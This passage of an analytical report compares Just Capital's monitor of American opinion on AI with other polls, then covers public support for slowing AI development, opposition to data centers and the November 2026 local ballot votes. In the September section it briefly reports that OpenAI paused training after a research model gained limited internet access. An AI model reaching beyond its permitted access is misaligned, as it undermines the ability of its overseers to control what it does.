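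It is less clear whether the answer options explain the gap between the monitor and the polls with no middle answer. In August, 56% of the monitor's respondents were positive, 21% were negative, and 23% were in the middle. If Harris had made the middle group choose and all of them had chosen "negative," the result would have been 56% to 44%, a net score of +12. It would have matched the even split that ABC News reported only if the "I don't know" answers that Just Capital left out came from about 10% of all respondents, and those people had all chosen "negative" too.

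That is possible but unlikely. In YouGov's survey of past effects, 30% rated AI's effect on their own lives as positive when they could also answer "neither." In the ABC News poll, which didn't offer that answer, 50% did. The two polls surveyed different people, but the comparison suggests that a good share of those in the middle lean positive when they have to choose. If the monitor's middle group split evenly, its score would stay at +35.

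### Panels and wording

Opt-in panels can overrepresent people who like AI, but don't always. YouGov's opt-in panel and Ipsos's probability panel gave almost the same results. YouGov's were +4 for people's own lives and -16 for society, and Ipsos's were +1 and -15. Roser had good reasons to exclude opt-in polls from his comparison, but including YouGov's would hardly have changed his conclusion.

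YouGov's question about past effects is also the closest match to the monitor's overall question. Both are about the respondent's own life up to now, with five ratings and a separate answer for people who aren't sure, and both surveys very probably used opt-in panels. Yet the scores were +4 and +35. The surveys are so similar in subject, period, answer options and use of an opt-in panel that these can't explain the 31-point difference.

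The surveys' dates don't explain the difference well either. YouGov finished its interviews on March 1 and Harris began the monitor's in August, so opinion could have improved in between, but the ABC News poll found an even split in October, days before the monitor reached +42. For timing to explain the difference, opinion would have had to rise by 30 points and fall back again without the fall appearing in the monitor's results.

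The remaining possible explanations are that Harris's particular sample differs from YouGov's, or that the two questionnaires present AI differently. Pollsters call a consistent gap between one organization's results and everyone else's a "house effect." The results of Just Capital's five-year question suggest there may be one here. Its score of +16 in October 2025 was 31 points above the -15 in the ABC News poll, the same gap as between the monitor and YouGov's survey. The exact match is a coincidence, given how different the dates and questions are, but both gaps are large and in the same direction.

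A house effect could come from who is in the panel. In the March Economist/YouGov poll, 62% of those who had seen AI used but never tried it expected entirely or mostly negative effects on society. A sample with too few of these people would make the public look more favorable to AI than it is. Differences in weighting could also cause a house effect. YouGov weights its samples by past vote and voter registration as well as by age, education and other traits, but it isn't known whether Harris does the same for the monitor.

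Wording and context could matter just as much. YouGov asked people to rate AI in a list that included computers and the internet, which most people like, and AI may have looked worse by comparison. The monitor covers only AI, and its questions about people as workers and customers may bring useful tools to mind.

In an older YouGov survey, from August 2025, answers varied with the topic of the question. On the ease and convenience of daily life, 41% of respondents said AI had had a positive impact and 24% a negative one. That net score of +17 is much higher than the +4 for people's lives as a whole the following winter, though the worsening mood may explain some of the difference. For workplace activities, the split was 38% to 23%. For customer service, it was 32% to 38%, a net score of −6, while the monitor's customer score a year later was +21.

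Harris interviewed the respondents and Just Capital wrote the questions for both the monitor and the five-year survey, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the sample from that of the wording. Just Capital could do so fairly cheaply by adding the ABC News question about whether AI is good or bad for the respondent personally to the next edition. A result near 50% would mean that the monitor's wording or scale produces the high scores, while a result near 70% would point to the sample.

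### Whittaker's claim

Martin Whittaker presented the monitor as evidence against an "assumption that Americans are against AI." Polls support that view when they ask about society, with most finding more negative answers than positive ones, usually by a wide margin. Whittaker has a better case on people's own lives. In October, about half of Americans said AI was good for them, though the headline of the ABC News article reported only that most people think AI is bad for society.

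Other surveys offer little support for his further claim that Americans' optimism is underappreciated. Their questions about what AI will do in people's own lives produced scores between +3 and -24, and most adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. The clearest sign of hope is that more people expect AI to speed up economic growth than don't, but the same respondents strongly doubted that it would create jobs.

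In a large probability sample with no connection to Just Capital, far more people say chatbots help their productivity than hurt it, so leaders are wrong to assume that ordinary people get nothing from AI. But the best outside estimate of how Americans rate AI's overall effect on their own lives is close to an even split. A company that planned around the monitor's score of +35 or more would probably overestimate how many of its customers and employees support it.

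## Polls and votes on safety, pace and data centers

The monitor has no question about safety, so the "broader safety concerns" in Just Capital's headline for the September edition came from elsewhere. In other polls that covered these concerns, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, as did most people who use AI every day.

### The September alarm

Much of the alarming news came between the August and September interviews. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Leaders of companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). OpenAI later wrote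 in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October because of its safety test results.

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

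Safety concerns also include more ordinary problems, such as data privacy. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports on an August 18 survey of 1,000 adults that asked supporters of a pause in AI development what they most wanted addressed during the pause. Data privacy and security came first, at 21%. Another 20% chose AI safety, meaning loss of control or harm caused by AI, and 16% chose the accuracy of AI's output. Nearly a quarter named no specific concern.

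The alarm seems to have barely changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected more harm than good and 34% more good than harm, almost the same as in March. The monitor showed no clear drop after the September news either. Quinnipiac's polls were six months apart, so a brief improvement over the summer could have hidden a later drop in its figures.

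Democrats are more likely than Republicans to consider AI's risks very serious. In an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans did so. The gap between liberals and conservatives in concern that AI will end humanity is fairly new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was little changed among conservatives, at 44%.

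### What people want done

In Just Capital's August survey, 72% of adults supported pausing or slowing AI development so that developers could evaluate each model release more carefully. Half of these supporters felt strongly. The September news can't have created this majority, because the survey took place earlier.

However, the question gives careful evaluation as a reason to slow down. Few people object to that, so someone who had never thought about the pace of AI could easily agree. The question also doesn't mention any drawbacks of slowing down. Just Capital could measure how much the reason matters by asking half of a sample the same question without it.

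Other pollsters asked about pace in different ways. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The survey used a probability panel and asked only whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Quinnipiac University offered four options for what AI companies should do. A Just Capital newsletter issue on data centers gave results for a question with a more drastic option, stopping AI development outright.

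| Survey | Timing, 2026 | What respondents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Just Capital, on a pause | August 18 | 72% supported pausing or slowing so that each release could be evaluated more carefully |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | September 24–28 | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30 | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
| Just Capital, on data centers | After May | 43% slow down and use only existing data centers, 16% stop outright, 24% continue at full speed |

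The AP-NORC result is probably the best single estimate of discontent with the pace of AI, because the question's wording includes no argument for either side. But it doesn't show what people want done, since a person can think AI is moving too fast and still doubt that anyone should, or could, slow it down.

Quinnipiac's question is a useful check on Just Capital's because respondents had to choose among several courses, so a tendency to agree with proposals can't explain the result. The two options for slowing or stopping together drew 77%. Support for stopping depends heavily on the terms, with 30% backing a stop until safety could be evaluated and 16% backing an outright stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, more than half said a slowdown would be good,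 according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

People also support regulation when a pollster mentions a drawback. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% were opposed. Most people wanted a slowdown anyway, so a question that mentioned higher prices or lost jobs would be a harder test of their support.

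In Just Capital's quarterly survey in July, the public, investors and corporate leaders were all more concerned about AI safety and security than about American competitiveness, though competition with China is the usual argument against slowing AI development. Just Capital reported that a further survey of 2,000 adults on September 14 and 15 found that the public wanted the United States and China to work together on AI safety.

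AP-NORC's survey found the same order of priorities. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control. Republicans cared more about competition and Democrats more about the environment.

People who put safety first can still care about the rivalry with China. In the August survey, 40% said it would be a major problem if the United States lost its technological or military dominance during a pause. Cooperation with China would ease the conflict between safety and dominance, because neither country would fall behind if both slowed down. But 35% saw the difficulty of getting foreign AI companies to cooperate as a major problem, so support for a pause may depend on whether people believe other countries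 would join.

People also have little confidence in those who would carry out such a policy. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents trusted the leaders of AI companies at least somewhat. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well.

### Why daily users want a slowdown

Among people who use AI every day, 78% support a slowdown, which is the best evidence that people can value AI and still want a slower pace.

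The two views are compatible because the monitor's overall score covers AI's effects so far, while a pause concerns models that companies haven't yet released and that will affect everyone. A pause would also affect daily users little in the short run. An accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot could keep using it and would only wait longer for a better one.

Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to create assignments and help with tests. She is also deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated that President Trump opposes regulating it. If she took part in the monitor, she could truthfully rate AI well for her own work and poorly for the future.

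Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 72% of daily AI users said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models, compared with 55% of all adults.

Daily users may know AI's faults better than the public does. They have probably seen a chatbot cite a source that doesn't exist or misread a spreadsheet, which gives them a practical reason to want more testing. The results on trust fit this explanation fairly well. Daily users were 17 points more likely than the public to say a pause would increase their trust in the models, but only 3 points more likely to say so about the companies (54% against 51%), so their doubts seem to be mainly about how well the technology works. Just Capital would need to ask them why they support a pause to confirm this.

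Heavy users on this panel may also agree more readily with whatever a survey proposes. The sample was not a probability sample, and some online respondents approve of almost everything. Daily users were more likely than the public to call each of five possible downsides of a pause a major problem, although people who support a pause more strongly might be expected to worry less about its downsides. For example, 40% of daily users called an economic downturn a major problem, compared with 26% of all adults.

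But daily users may also have thought about the subject more and taken both sides of it seriously. A habit of agreeing with survey statements should have raised their trust in companies as much as their trust in models, but it didn't. It also can't explain their views on oversight, because respondents had to pick one body to monitor AI safety. Daily users were more likely than the public to choose a coalition of AI companies, by 29% to 18%. Many of those who want a slowdown may therefore be quite friendly to the industry.

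If one in ten daily users supported any proposal put to them, support among the rest would be about 76% instead of 78%. For support among the rest to fall to 50%, more than half of daily users would have to be answering that way. Automatic agreement could therefore explain part of the gap between daily users and everyone else, but it could hardly explain why most daily users are in support. A mild tendency to agree among many sincere respondents is harder to rule out.

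The gap is modest. Just Capital doesn't give the number of daily users in the survey, but if they were a quarter of the sample, support among everyone else was about 70%, or 8 points lower. With groups of 250 and 750 people, chance could easily produce a gap almost that large. People who used AI a few times a week were as supportive as daily users, at 78%. Those who used it less often were more likely to be unsure but no more likely to be opposed, so part of the gap is that frequent users are more likely to have an opinion.

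The groups differ more clearly in how strongly they support a pause. Among daily users, 49% strongly supported one, compared with 29% of those who used AI a few times a week and 36% of all adults. But no published result shows whether the same people rate their own experience of AI well and also want it slowed. The monitor has no question about a pause, and the August survey on the pause had none about what AI had done for the respondent. Adding a question about a pause to the monitor would show whether the two views overlap.

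### Opposition to data centers

The environment is the only subject with a negative score in the monitor, and respondents connect it in their written answers with data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Data centers are a more concrete test of this worry than a rating of AI's effect on nature, because people can picture the building and may have a say in whether it is built.

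In May, Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their area. Whittaker cited that figure in his newsletter and compared it with a newer Just Capital poll, in which 47% were opposed, 39% were in favor and 13% were undecided. He suggested that opposition might be less intense than it seems, and called the results encouraging for anyone who wants the United States to lead in AI.

Whittaker quotes neither question in full, and the wording could matter a lot. Gallup's figure is for opposition to data centers in the respondent's area, while Just Capital's is for data centers in general. A person may accept that the country needs data centers and still not want one nearby.

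Just Capital tested whether local objections explained the opposition by asking about a data center ten miles away. 49% opposed it and 37% supported it, close to the general result, and Whittaker concluded that "not in my backyard" concerns weren't the main motive. But ten miles is too far for a good test. People that far away won't hear the cooling fans or see the building from their windows, and in many places it would be in another town. A question about a site one mile away would show much more about local objections.

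Undecided people can't explain all of the difference from Gallup. Even if everyone who took no side on the ten-mile question had been opposed, total opposition would be 63%, still 8 points below Gallup's figure. The remaining gap could come from distance, other differences in wording or the people surveyed. Just Capital's surveys have tended to find more favorable views of AI than other polls, so its sample may have mattered here too. The October survey for ABC News, which used a probability sample, found that most Americans opposed more data centers, so Just Capital's 47% looks somewhat low.

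Just Capital's own results also vary with the question. While 47% opposed data centers, 59% wanted AI development either stopped or limited to existing data center capacity, and both of those options, taken literally, rule out new construction. Some respondents evidently favored slower development without working out what it meant for construction, or didn't see a limit to existing capacity as opposition to data centers.

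Opposition to data centers is an imperfect measure of environmental worry. Among opponents, 34% cited rising electricity and utility bills and 22% cited environmental impact, or about 16% and 10% of all adults. People can object to a data center because of their utility bills without thinking much about carbon emissions or rivers, although heavy electricity use is behind both complaints.

Opponents also seem open to negotiation. Just Capital reported that 51% of them could still change their minds, and that a direct share in the benefits was most likely to persuade them. That is easy to say in a survey, but an actual offer from a developer would have to compete with campaigners' warnings about noise, water and bills.

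Concern about AI's environmental effects is less partisan than concern about some other environmental issues. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* describes a 2025 poll from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll, but the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. That may help explain why campaigns against data centers have attracted supporters from both parties.

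### The votes of November 3

On November 3, 2026, dozens of communities voted on data centers. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers on all but one. Overall, 77% of voters rejected data center development, according to Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

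The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. About 75% of its voters rejected limits on large industrial developments such as data centers, according to a Fortune article quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Fortune counted 45 measures, not 41. Such totals depend on what counts as a data center measure and on the dates covered. By November 13, voters had decided 47 measures that year, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

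The measures varied a good deal in strength. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio communities that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts of power and five that banned them outright. Illinois voters considered moratoriums, restrictions and advisory questions, whose results don't bind officials. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), an online tracker of the results, counts advisory questions alongside bans and zoning referendums. Mahoney therefore overgeneralizes in saying that voters everywhere but Harwood banned construction or halted planned projects.

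Votes provide some evidence that is not available from polls. A survey respondent gives up nothing by opposing a data center, but a town that bans one may lose jobs and property tax revenue. Voters also had months to hear arguments from both sides, and in Ohio a group aligned with the AI industry spent heavily on the campaign. Votes don't rely on online panels or weighting, or count opinions that people invented because a pollster asked. The size of the majorities suggests that opposition was firm enough to survive a campaign, at least in these places, which casts some doubt on how many opponents would really change their minds.

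The places that voted were not a national sample, though. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, together about two-thirds of the total. Residents, not officials, began more than half of the measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the campaign group Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all the amendments passed.

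The 77% can't be compared directly with Gallup's 71% or Just Capital's 47%, because people are most likely to organize a vote where a developer has proposed a site or a neighboring town has had trouble with one. Towns where few people mind data centers usually have no reason to hold a vote. A country split evenly on the question could still produce 40 lopsided results if campaigners collected enough signatures only where three-quarters of residents agreed with them.

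There is some evidence that the Ohio towns weren't very unusual for their state. Trapnell reports that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. However, a temporary ban is milder than a permanent one. Ohioans may also have stronger views than people elsewhere because their state already has more than 200 data centers.

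The votes also don't show why people opposed data centers. Jamil Davis, an organizer in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Other voters worried about water, noise, air pollution or the loss of land. Someone who wanted to stop AI altogether could cast the same vote as a daily user who only objected to the site. A vote against a data center is therefore compatible with the monitor's finding that many people like what AI does for them at work.

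Statewide races involved many more people, but their results are harder to interpret. Candidates who called for a pause in data center construction won the governorships of Georgia and Maine, and in Ohio Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after making data centers central to his campaign. As Ruddock points out, statewide victories rarely depend on one issue, and voters in November were also thinking about grocery and gas prices.
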